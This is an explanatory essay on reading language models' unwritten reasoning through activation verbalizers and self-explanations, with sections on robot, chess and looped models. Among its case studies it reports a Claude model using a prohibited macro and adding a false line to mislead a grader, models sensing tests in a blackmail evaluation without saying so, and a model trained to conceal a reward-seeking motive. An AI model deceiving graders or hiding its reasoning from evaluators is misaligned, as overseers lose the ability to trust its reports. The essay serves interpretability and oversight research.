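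To make the errors easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. It compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average squared error when guessing the average activation)

Suppose the original vector is (1, 0), the average activation is (0.2, 0.4) and the rebuilt vector is (0.88, 0.475). Guessing the average gives an error of 0.8² + 0.4², or 0.80. Using the rebuilt vector gives an error of 0.12² + 0.475², or about 0.24. If these were the average errors over all activations, the FVE would be 1 − 0.24/0.80, or 0.70, compared with 1 for perfect rebuilding.

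At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never taken a late-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to write such a summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

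The warm start also keeps the descriptions readable. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, because the loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor. The finished autoencoders don't seem to rely on a private code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But the verbalizer learned to describe a model's thoughts from Claude's guesses about them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

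### A planned rhyme and an unmentioned reward

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 was already considering rhymes such as "rabbit" before it began the second line. The autoencoder's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that Opus 4.6 was also considering the rhyme before it began the line.

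To test whether this plan affected the poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break, a technique called steering. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending with a mouse in the house of a cat.

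In a thought log, the plan would be the goal of ending the couplet with "rabbit". The word appears in the poem only at the end of the second line. However, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of the activation at the end of the formula so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. Steering the model with the difference made odd answers much more common. The edit concerned only the reward, but it changed the model's choice of number, as we would expect if the model had acted on a belief about the reward. The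 behaviour depended on the size of the reward, though, and the effect did not seem to carry over to Anthropic's public interface.

### Unwritten suspicion of being tested

Anthropic puts its models through simulated dilemmas before releasing them. In one, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether Claude resorts to blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and did not mention in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But the verbalizer's descriptions included the statement "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

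To measure how common such suspicions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. An AI grader then decided whether each description showed awareness of a test, and they flagged a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

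Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these rates:

| Setting | Transcripts flagged for suspicion |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability | 26% |
| A safety test of destructive actions while writing code | 16% |
| Real use of claude.ai, by people who allowed training on their data | Under 1% |

In the safety test, Claude never wrote that it suspected anything. The autoencoder flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no transcript contained a stated suspicion.

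Because a single flagged description is enough to flag a transcript, small grading errors can greatly inflate the rates. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.3% of descriptions independently, it would flag 1 − 0.997⁵⁰, or about 14%, of transcripts from a model with no suspicions. But fewer than 1% of transcripts from real use were flagged, so the error rate on ordinary conversations must be below about 0.02% per description. The error rate could still be higher on test questions, since their wording often sounds like a test.

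The autoencoder also misses suspicions. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected suspicion of being tested less often than Claude expressed it in writing. One reason is that only 50 tokens were sampled from a response several thousand tokens long. But the autoencoder's descriptions did not mention suspicion even at tokens right next to a written one.

### Unwritten reasoning about grading

In a pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers examined a training task that prohibited macros, which are small stored programs. The model used a macro anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. According to the verbalizer, the model was thinking about how someone would grade the task and regarded the added line as a way to mislead the grader. The model's output never mentioned a grader. The false line alone is evidence of concealment, but only the verbalizer's reading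 indicates whom the model meant to deceive.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions similar cases from Claude Opus 4.8, in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output referred to. Anthropic says in the summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5 that awareness of tests and grading was again "significant, and not always verbalized". It also says that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier models about being tested. Models therefore differ in how much of this suspicion they write down, and a rate measured for Opus 4.6 may not apply to its successors.

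### Checking a suspicion that nobody can observe

There is no record of what Opus 4.6 believed about these tests, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a belief and checked whether measured suspicion moved in the expected direction. In one check, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about identifying a compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab and wanted help. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

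They also steered the model using the difference between its activations for a prompt with a statement that it was being tested and those for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this direction raised the measured suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the suspicion.

Neither check fully distinguishes a belief that a test is under way from the mere topic of testing. Making an exam question more realistic removes the wording that sounds like an exam, so a reader that only restated the text would also report less suspicion. The steering direction comes from prompts about testing, so it might represent only that topic. Better evidence comes from three safety evaluations, in which subtracting the direction reduced the suspicions that Claude wrote down as well as the measured ones. The direction therefore influences whether Claude writes that it is being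 tested, as we would expect of a belief.

Some descriptions have led researchers to other kinds of evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

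In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account. A user would have wrongly assumed that the answer came from the tool.

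Ground truth is firmer when researchers have trained a hidden motive into a model. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed an automated scoring system would reward, including adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor with access to an autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. But the verbalizer, the part of the autoencoder that describes activations, began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had learned about the scoring system from the same documents. Its descriptions may draw on that knowledge as well as on the activations.

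### Invented details

Many statements in the descriptions are false. In the rhyme example, the verbalizer quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for openly available models. For each one, more than 75% of the claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. When a passage explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, one autoencoder's description gave the real name first as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell.

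The descriptions were still useful. An AI judge that saw only them could correctly answer 79% to 86% of multiple-choice questions about features of the source such as its topic, mood or grammar. Lek and colleagues' measure is also strict about the claims most relevant here. It could count a true statement that the model suspected a test as unsupported, because the suspicion isn't in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three other models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the loss only tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can do that. For example, if the verbalizer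 wrote "Kristopher Ellis" whenever a passage revealed someone's real name, the reconstructor could learn to associate "Kristopher Ellis" with such passages. Šekrst and Geld argue that people make the same mistake with chains of thought when they treat text that a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report of that process.

Anthropic's researchers look for general themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Both kinds of claim were more often true. But the researchers could verify this only for claims about the input text, so nobody knows whether it also holds for claims about the model's thoughts.

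### Nearby words and the reader's own knowledge

A reader can also be accurate without revealing anything new. Activations carry a lot of information about recent words, and most of the Activation Oracles' training consisted of recovering those words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether such readers provide any information that isn't in the input text.

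In early 2026, researchers tested the oracles for two Qwen3 models on this point. They collected short passages that could follow either a complete problem or one with missing information. For example, one version of a problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other gave only its area. Each passage had the same words in both cases, so only the activations could show which problem came before it. The oracle gave the same verdict on 53 of 54 passages and never identified the missing information. However, the model's activations may not have encoded that anything was missing, in which case the oracle could not have detected it.

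The oracle had other problems in the same tests. When it had to predict the result of a calculation the model was about to give, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the result was −8,369. About half of its responses to questions about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. It was only slightly better than guessing at detecting whether the model had changed an answer to please the user, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

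The reader's answers can also reflect what it learned in training. The oracle for Qwen3 is a trained copy of Qwen3, which has learned more about politically sensitive events in China than its answers normally include. When researchers asked the oracle what the model was withholding about Tiananmen Square, they couldn't tell whether its answers came from the activations or from its own training. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations.

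Anthropic's summary of the work on Activation Oracles describes a subtler version of this. A model may have noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An activation reader trained to work out where people come from could draw that conclusion itself from those facts, which are all in the activations, and present it as the model's belief.

Unwritten reasoning raises the same difficulty. Researchers applied Anthropic's released autoencoders to competition mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. One problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description of Gemma's activation contained the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Few descriptions were this coherent, and many listed several methods or answers. The verbalizer could also have inferred only the problem and its answer, then generated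 the working itself. For 39 easy problems that a small Qwen model solved, the vector rebuilt from the description was closer to the original than a single fixed vector was in only ten cases. Much of the error was the same for every problem, and the descriptions did distinguish one problem from another. But they barely reflected the numbers in a problem, which any real working would depend on.

### Whether the readers explain behaviour

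A description may mention everything relevant and still not explain why the model acted as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although it can return numbers up to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named max and min, but in only 1 of 30 when they were named a and b.

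They then gave another AI model the transcript and had it predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could also use an Activation Oracle or an autoencoder. The readers sometimes supplied useful evidence, but their misleading output cancelled out the benefit. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoders described the feature as a cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

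More accurate rebuilding may not solve this, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that it does not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

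### Later improvements

Some of the Activation Oracles' poor results came from how researchers scored them. The oracle for Qwen3 tends to answer "No" whatever the question. On a later version of the test that looks for answers changed to please the user, its stated answers were no better than chance. When researchers instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", it scored 0.83.

Repeating a question also helps to identify guesses. In a version of the Taboo test, the oracle named the secret word in about 47% of single answers. When researchers asked ten times and accepted a word only if at least eight answers agreed, the accepted words were right 94% of the time, but only 19% of the examples met that threshold.

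*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the vagueness to the LatentQA questions, whose answers often can't be found in the activations. It replaces them with questions drawn from a model's own chains of thought. An AI model splits each trace in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations. With this data and a few other changes, the oracles became much less vague and invented slightly less, but their ability to find the right answer improved only a little. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without seeing the question, so the question can't influence its reading, and a second model answers from that text alone.

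Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier tokens. At the end of training they added a reward for claims that the source text confirmed and a penalty for claims that it contradicted. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate about the text. When they used the reward for longer, the verbalizer's claims became vague and hedged.

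Lek and colleagues changed the training signal instead, because the usual loss doesn't reward every true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is one of the first two. Those two average to (0, 0), as do all four, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation. If the copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can use the description to identify the activation as (1, 0). Unsupported claims increased less during this training, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

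### Omitted information and omitted attitudes

A thought log needs to record a stance, such as belief, as well as a proposition, and many of these results provide only the proposition. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess the native language of people who had written essays in English, the age of bloggers, and the period of old books. In each case, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't state when asked. But the test doesn't show that the model had formed a belief about the writer, and the verbalizer that produced the descriptions may have worked out some of the answers itself.

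The measured suspicion of a test comes closer to a stance, but the grading was not strict. The grader counted a mention of a task matching the SWE-bench format, although a model can recognize a format without believing it is being tested. The grader's verdicts also depend on the verbalizer's wording, which began as an imitation of Claude's guesses.

Chalmers judges a state by its causes and effects, which is a better test than the wording of a description. By that test, the reward experiment is the best evidence of an unwritten belief, because editing what the model apparently believed changed what it did. The planned rhyme is similar evidence of a goal, but it is weaker because the edit contained the new word. In both cases the model answered without writing out any reasoning, so they show that a model can have attitudes it doesn't write down, but not that a trace left them out. The blackmail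 transcript does include written reasoning, but the evidence for a suspicion there is the description itself and the steering results from other transcripts.

None of this measures how strong an attitude is. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is the share of problems on which at least one description mentioned a test, not how likely Claude thought it was that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using such figures only to compare one evaluation or condition with another. A log would have to record a credence for each problem, because a model that briefly considers whether it is being tested may act very differently from one that is sure it is.

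## Explanations written for systems that did not reason in text

Claude Opus 4.6 gave an even number to a user who had asked for an odd one. It wrote no reasoning first, so there was no trace in which it could have mentioned the reward. A user can still ask such a model how it reached its answer, and a developer can train a separate program to explain the moves of a system that has no language. Both explanations are written after the output, so they fall under the limit that Chalmers calls restricted generality.

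### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

To find out whether such an explanation is true, researchers need to know how the model reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues worked this out for some short prompts in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in which 30 million "features" stand in for part of the network. Each feature is inactive most of the time, and many respond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6. Lindsey and colleagues traced which features activate which others and drew diagrams of the steps between a prompt and an answer.

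When the model adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and concludes that the total is near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and looks up in a memorized table that such a sum ends in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the answer.

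Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the sum in one word. It answered 95, and they asked how it got there. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The diagram shows the model combining the 6 and the 9, but it doesn't show it carrying a 1. The model got the tens digit from its estimate, which is missing from its explanation.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of the same research for general readers, suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had to learn to add in a single pass without such a guide, and it developed its own method. Nothing in this account of training would make the model's explanation match its method.

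A reader could not have discovered the mistake by checking the arithmetic or asking about other sums, because carrying gives the same totals as the method the model used. If the model had written the same words before its answer, later passes could have read the carried 1 from the text and used it.

The evidence for the diagram comes partly from changing features in the original model. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This shows the table affects the model's output, but it doesn't confirm every part of the diagram. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter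 of the prompts they tried, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the network does. A carrying step could exist in a part they missed, although the two paths they found are enough to produce the answer.

### Predicting the answers to altered questions

Researchers can't draw such a diagram for most answers, so they often test whether an explanation helps predict the model's behaviour. In the version described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses how the model will answer the altered one. The predictor then guesses again after seeing the model's explanation of its answer to the original question.

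Suppose a model recommends the 9:10 train for an 11:00 meeting without written reasoning and, when asked why, cites the risk that the 9:40 will be late. If the meeting moves to 13:00, someone who believes this explanation should expect the model to switch to the later train. If the model had cited a cheaper fare, they should expect it to stay with the 9:10. Asking the model again with the new meeting time shows which prediction is right.

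Early results were discouraging. In a 2023 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they predicted the models' behaviour (described in Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*).

More recent models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them from medical, business and census data. A typical question describes a patient and asks whether the patient has heart disease, and the altered question describes another patient who differs in at most two respects. Five other AI models made the predictions. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

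score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.0% of the time without the explanations and 81.4% with them. The explanations therefore raised accuracy by 7.4 of a possible 26 points, a score of about 28%. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and AI models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

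Some of this gain has little to do with how the model reached its answer. The predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% with one. An explanation from almost any source might correct that bias.

Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family, such as Gemma 3 or GPT-5, had written for the same answer. For the Gemma 3 models, which don't write a chain of thought, the score fell only from 35.0% to 33.2%, and for the GPT-5 models it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model that had no access to the first model's workings could therefore provide most of what the original explanations offered.

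Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining few points to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. But a model could have this advantage without any record of how it reached a particular answer. If it generally treats chest pain as the best sign of heart disease, its explanation will probably include that view, and its answer for the next patient will probably follow it. The explanation would then describe a standing opinion, which is a dispositional attitude in a thought log, and might still be wrong about what decided the first case.

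Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in another way, using models run without reasoning, and found none. They trained each of two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model predicted it.

Explanations that help on average can still include seriously misleading ones. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle it had stated could not have decided both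 cases.

The same paper compares models with reasoning on and off. If explanations needed a trace to be accurate, they should become much less useful when the model writes none. In the experiment that swapped explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's own explanations scored 33.9% with reasoning off and 39.8% at the highest setting. GPT-5.2's scored 31.6% and 36.4%, but in a separate comparison of reasoning levels its scores differed by no more than the margin of error. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations in the Qwen 3 models' answers predicted behaviour better than their chains of thought did. The explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722, so the relevant reasons may have been easier to find in the explanations. Either way, a text can help predict a model's behaviour even if the model did not use it to reach the answer.

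Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer, so even with reasoning off, these figures include some explanations that came first. An explanation that comes first is in effect a short chain of thought. The questions were also simple yes-or-no judgements, for which a reasoning trace may add little.

In another test, the researcher asks the model for a small edit to the input that would change its decision, then runs the edited input to see whether the decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at this, and that their edits more often target the evidence people would point to. Prompting that guided the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human judgement, but less likely to change the decision. The paper concludes that such edits are useful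 evidence of what a model relies on, but do not give direct access to its reasoning.

People's explanations of their own choices have a similar weakness. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible general theories, much as an onlooker would.

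### What a Frogger player might have said

A language model at least explains its answer with the same network that produced it, but an explanation for a system without language has to come from somewhere else. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, trained a network to explain the moves of a program that plays Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road full of traffic and then a river on floating logs.

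The researchers had 12 people think aloud as they played and collected 225 remarks matched to moves. From these they wrote a set of rules that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. The network then learned to translate the position before a move, the move and the position after it into such a sentence. On new positions, its sentence matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common rule was right at most 20% of the time. These scores measure how well the network reproduced rules based on human remarks, not whether a remark gives the program's reason for moving.

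In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves in a version of the game with a new story. One gave the network's explanations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed utility values, which estimate how good each possible move is. People ranked the first robot highest and the third lowest. For many game-playing programs, though, utility values are the nearest thing to a true explanation. A program trained by Q-learning, for example, learns a score for each possible move in each situation and plays the move with the highest score.

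Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, repeated the work with remarks from real players instead of generated ones. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation. Sixty players provided more than 2,000 examples. For a move to the right, the trained network could produce the explanation that a more central position would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

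To evaluate these explanations, 128 people watched videos of five moves. Each came with the network's explanation, the best human remark for that move, and a random human remark. The participants rated how far each one:

- made them confident in the frog's ability;
- seemed human;
- justified the move;
- helped them understand it.

The network's explanations scored much higher than the random remarks and lower than the best human ones. But none of the four ratings depends on why the frog moved. Ehsan and colleagues took the five moves from human players and passed them to the network, so the explanations people rated were not about an AI system's decisions.

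The design would have had the same problem if a program had chosen the moves. The network receives only the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. If one program moved right to avoid a car and another because it always moves right on that row, the network would receive the same input and write the same explanation for both. People would rate the explanation the same both times, although it could be true of only one of the programs.

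A further comparison suggests that people can like explanations less when they are limited to what the program could see. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning program could play well while receiving only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog. One version of the explaining network received the same window, and the other received the whole board. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the frog, 15 people chose the window version and 48 chose the whole-board version. Those 48 liked its detail and apparent long-term planning. But if the program playing the game received only the window, any reason that referred to something outside it would be false.

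Ehsan and colleagues wrote in both papers that these explanations need not reveal the true decision process, and argued that people would find them quick and easy to understand. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, describes the first stage as an attempt to show that a network could generate satisfactory explanations.

### Checking explanations of driving and chess against the network

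An explanation written outside a system can still be evidence about the system if something inside it constrains the explanation. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues tried this with a driving network in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018). The network predicts from video how a car should accelerate and turn. It also produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the image. A second network writes explanations, for example that the car is slowing down because the light ahead is red. In one version, the second network uses the driving network's attention map directly. In another, training penalizes it for attending to different parts of the image than the driving network does.

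This rules out some false explanations that the Frogger network could give. If the driving network gave no weight to the traffic light, the explaining network would be less likely to mention it. But an attention map shows where the network found information, not what it did with it. A car waiting at a red light occupies almost the same part of the image as the light, and either could be the reason for braking. The explanations' wording also came from people who watched recordings of human drivers and described why the car acted as it did. They knew no more about the network's reasons than the Frogger players knew about the program's.

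Lisa Schut and colleagues avoided borrowed wording in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They compared AlphaZero's activations for its preferred lines of play with those for weaker alternatives, and looked for directions that separated the two. Each direction was a possible concept used by AlphaZero. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another network choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions and it seemed to be missing from human games.

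Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved, though the sample was small and practice could account for some of the improvement. The test still has an advantage over the Frogger ratings, because a grandmaster who liked a concept but had misunderstood it would have kept choosing the wrong moves.

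The concepts from AlphaZero came without verbal descriptions. If a grandmaster describes one as giving up material for space, that is a new hypothesis that someone would have to test against AlphaZero's activations or moves. A concept is also not the same as an attitude, such as an expectation. If a direction is active when AlphaZero gives up a pawn, we can't tell from that whether the program expects to win the pawn back.

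### Robots that write before they act

Developers can also make the text part of the process. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They are built on language models and can write about a scene before they act. DeepThinkVLA, a robot model with 2.9 billion weights, describes the objects in front of it and the next step of its task, then produces ten small movements at once and starts again. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes a short reason and then plots the car's path. Other models use different intermediate steps, such as CoT-VLA's predicted images of what will happen next, which a person can look at but not easily rewrite.

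In these models the text comes before the action and is part of the input that produces it, so Chalmers's restriction doesn't exclude them. The text may still have no effect, because the model could take everything it needs from the camera and the instruction. Researchers can test this by changing the text and watching what the robot does.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning text or in both, so that "turn on the stove", for example, became "turn on the cream cheese box". They then measured how often the robot completed the original task:

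| Instruction | Reasoning text | Change in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Right object | Right object | None (reference) |
| Right object | Wrong object | −20.8 |
| Wrong object | Right object | −38.0 |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | −85.8 |

With the wrong instruction, the correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks. In one run with the right instruction and altered text, the robot picked up the cream cheese box instead of turning on the stove. The text therefore affects what the robot does, but the instruction also affects its movements directly. The drops in success from changing each one separately add up to 58.8 points, much less than the drop from changing both, which suggests that a correct instruction can partly make up for an error in the reasoning text, and vice versa.

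The size of these effects depends on the setting. Many of the substituted names referred to objects that were not on the table, so some failures may have occurred because the request was impossible. Trinh and colleagues also found that altering the reasoning reduced performance less in other sets of tasks, where the goal depends less on language. Models also differ in how closely they follow their own text. TRAP, an experiment that Trinh and colleagues cite, paired reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. The model GraspVLA carried out the task in the reasoning in 94% of trials and never the one in the instruction.

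Wrong names are a drastic change. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the reasoning more accurate instead. They trained a separate model to read the camera image and the unfinished text and estimate how likely the completed text was to be correct. When that likelihood was low, their method favoured next words that raised it. They did not change the driving or robot model, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the text.

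For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct traces rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. Collisions fell by 30.4% on the 300 simulated drives where the unaided model had performed worst. In one scene, the model had written that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with text that mentioned the arrow and called for a stop, the planned path slowed towards the stop line. Its average distance from the correct path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

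DeepThinkVLA's reasoning improved about as much. Its statements about whether the robot was holding an object went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, and its choices of the next action from 68.8% to 85.9%, but its success rate over 1,509 attempts at simulated tasks hardly changed.

Trinh and colleagues found that this same model's behaviour changed a lot when they altered the names of objects. Karnik and colleagues point to a finding from that work that helps to explain the difference. The part of the model that produces movements responds to which objects the text mentions, but hardly at all to the order of the steps, words about location or whether the sentences make sense. An object's name can therefore guide the arm while a claim about the arm's grip in the same trace has almost no effect on its movements.

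Correcting a trace also does not necessarily make it a better record of the model's state. In one case, DeepThinkVLA wrote that the gripper was holding the cream cheese when the gripper was still approaching it. Karnik and colleagues replaced this with a true description, but the arm's next movements stayed almost the same, so neither description is good evidence of whether the model represented the cream cheese as already in its grip. Researchers would have to examine the activations to find that out, for example with a probe, as they would for a robot that writes nothing.

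## Looped, latent and diffusion models

Several newer designs fall between a robot that writes nothing and a chatbot that writes pages of reasoning, which seem to be on opposite sides of the limit Chalmers calls restricted generality. These designs are language models, and most write a trace, but they can do much more of their reasoning in activations than a standard model can.

### Repeating the layers

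Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka describes, is a small looped model with 22 layers. The output of layer 22 goes back into layer 1 and all the layers run again, so each token gets 44 layers of computation. Because both runs use the same weights, the layers take up about half as much memory as 44 different layers would, but they need about as much computation.

Huginn, a model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, repeats only its middle. Each token goes through two opening layers, then several times through the same group of four layers, and finally through two closing layers. On each loop, the group receives its own previous output and the output of the opening layers, so it doesn't lose track of the input. The amount of computation per token is:

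layers of computation = opening layers + (looped layers × loops) + closing layers

Huginn stores only eight different layers, but it applies 2 + 4 × 8 + 2, or 36, layers when run with eight loops, and 260 with 64 loops. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Huginn stopped improving after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but continued to improve with more loops on school mathematics and programming.

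Serial depth grows in the same way. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. By their formula, the 100-layer model in the squaring example had a depth of 9,000, so running all its layers twice would give 18,000, and five times would give 45,000. With a single run through its layers before each token, that model had to write down four intermediate results. With two loops it can do 200 steps before each token, so it has to write down only two, and with five loops it can do all 500 steps and write only the answer.

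A looped model's trace doesn't show how many loops went into each word. The loops seem to add steps rather than knowledge. In a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, looping hardly changed how much a model could memorize, but it improved its answers to multi-step mathematics problems. A looped model would therefore not necessarily have more beliefs than a standard one, but it could draw more conclusions from them without writing anything down.

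### Passing on a vector instead of a word

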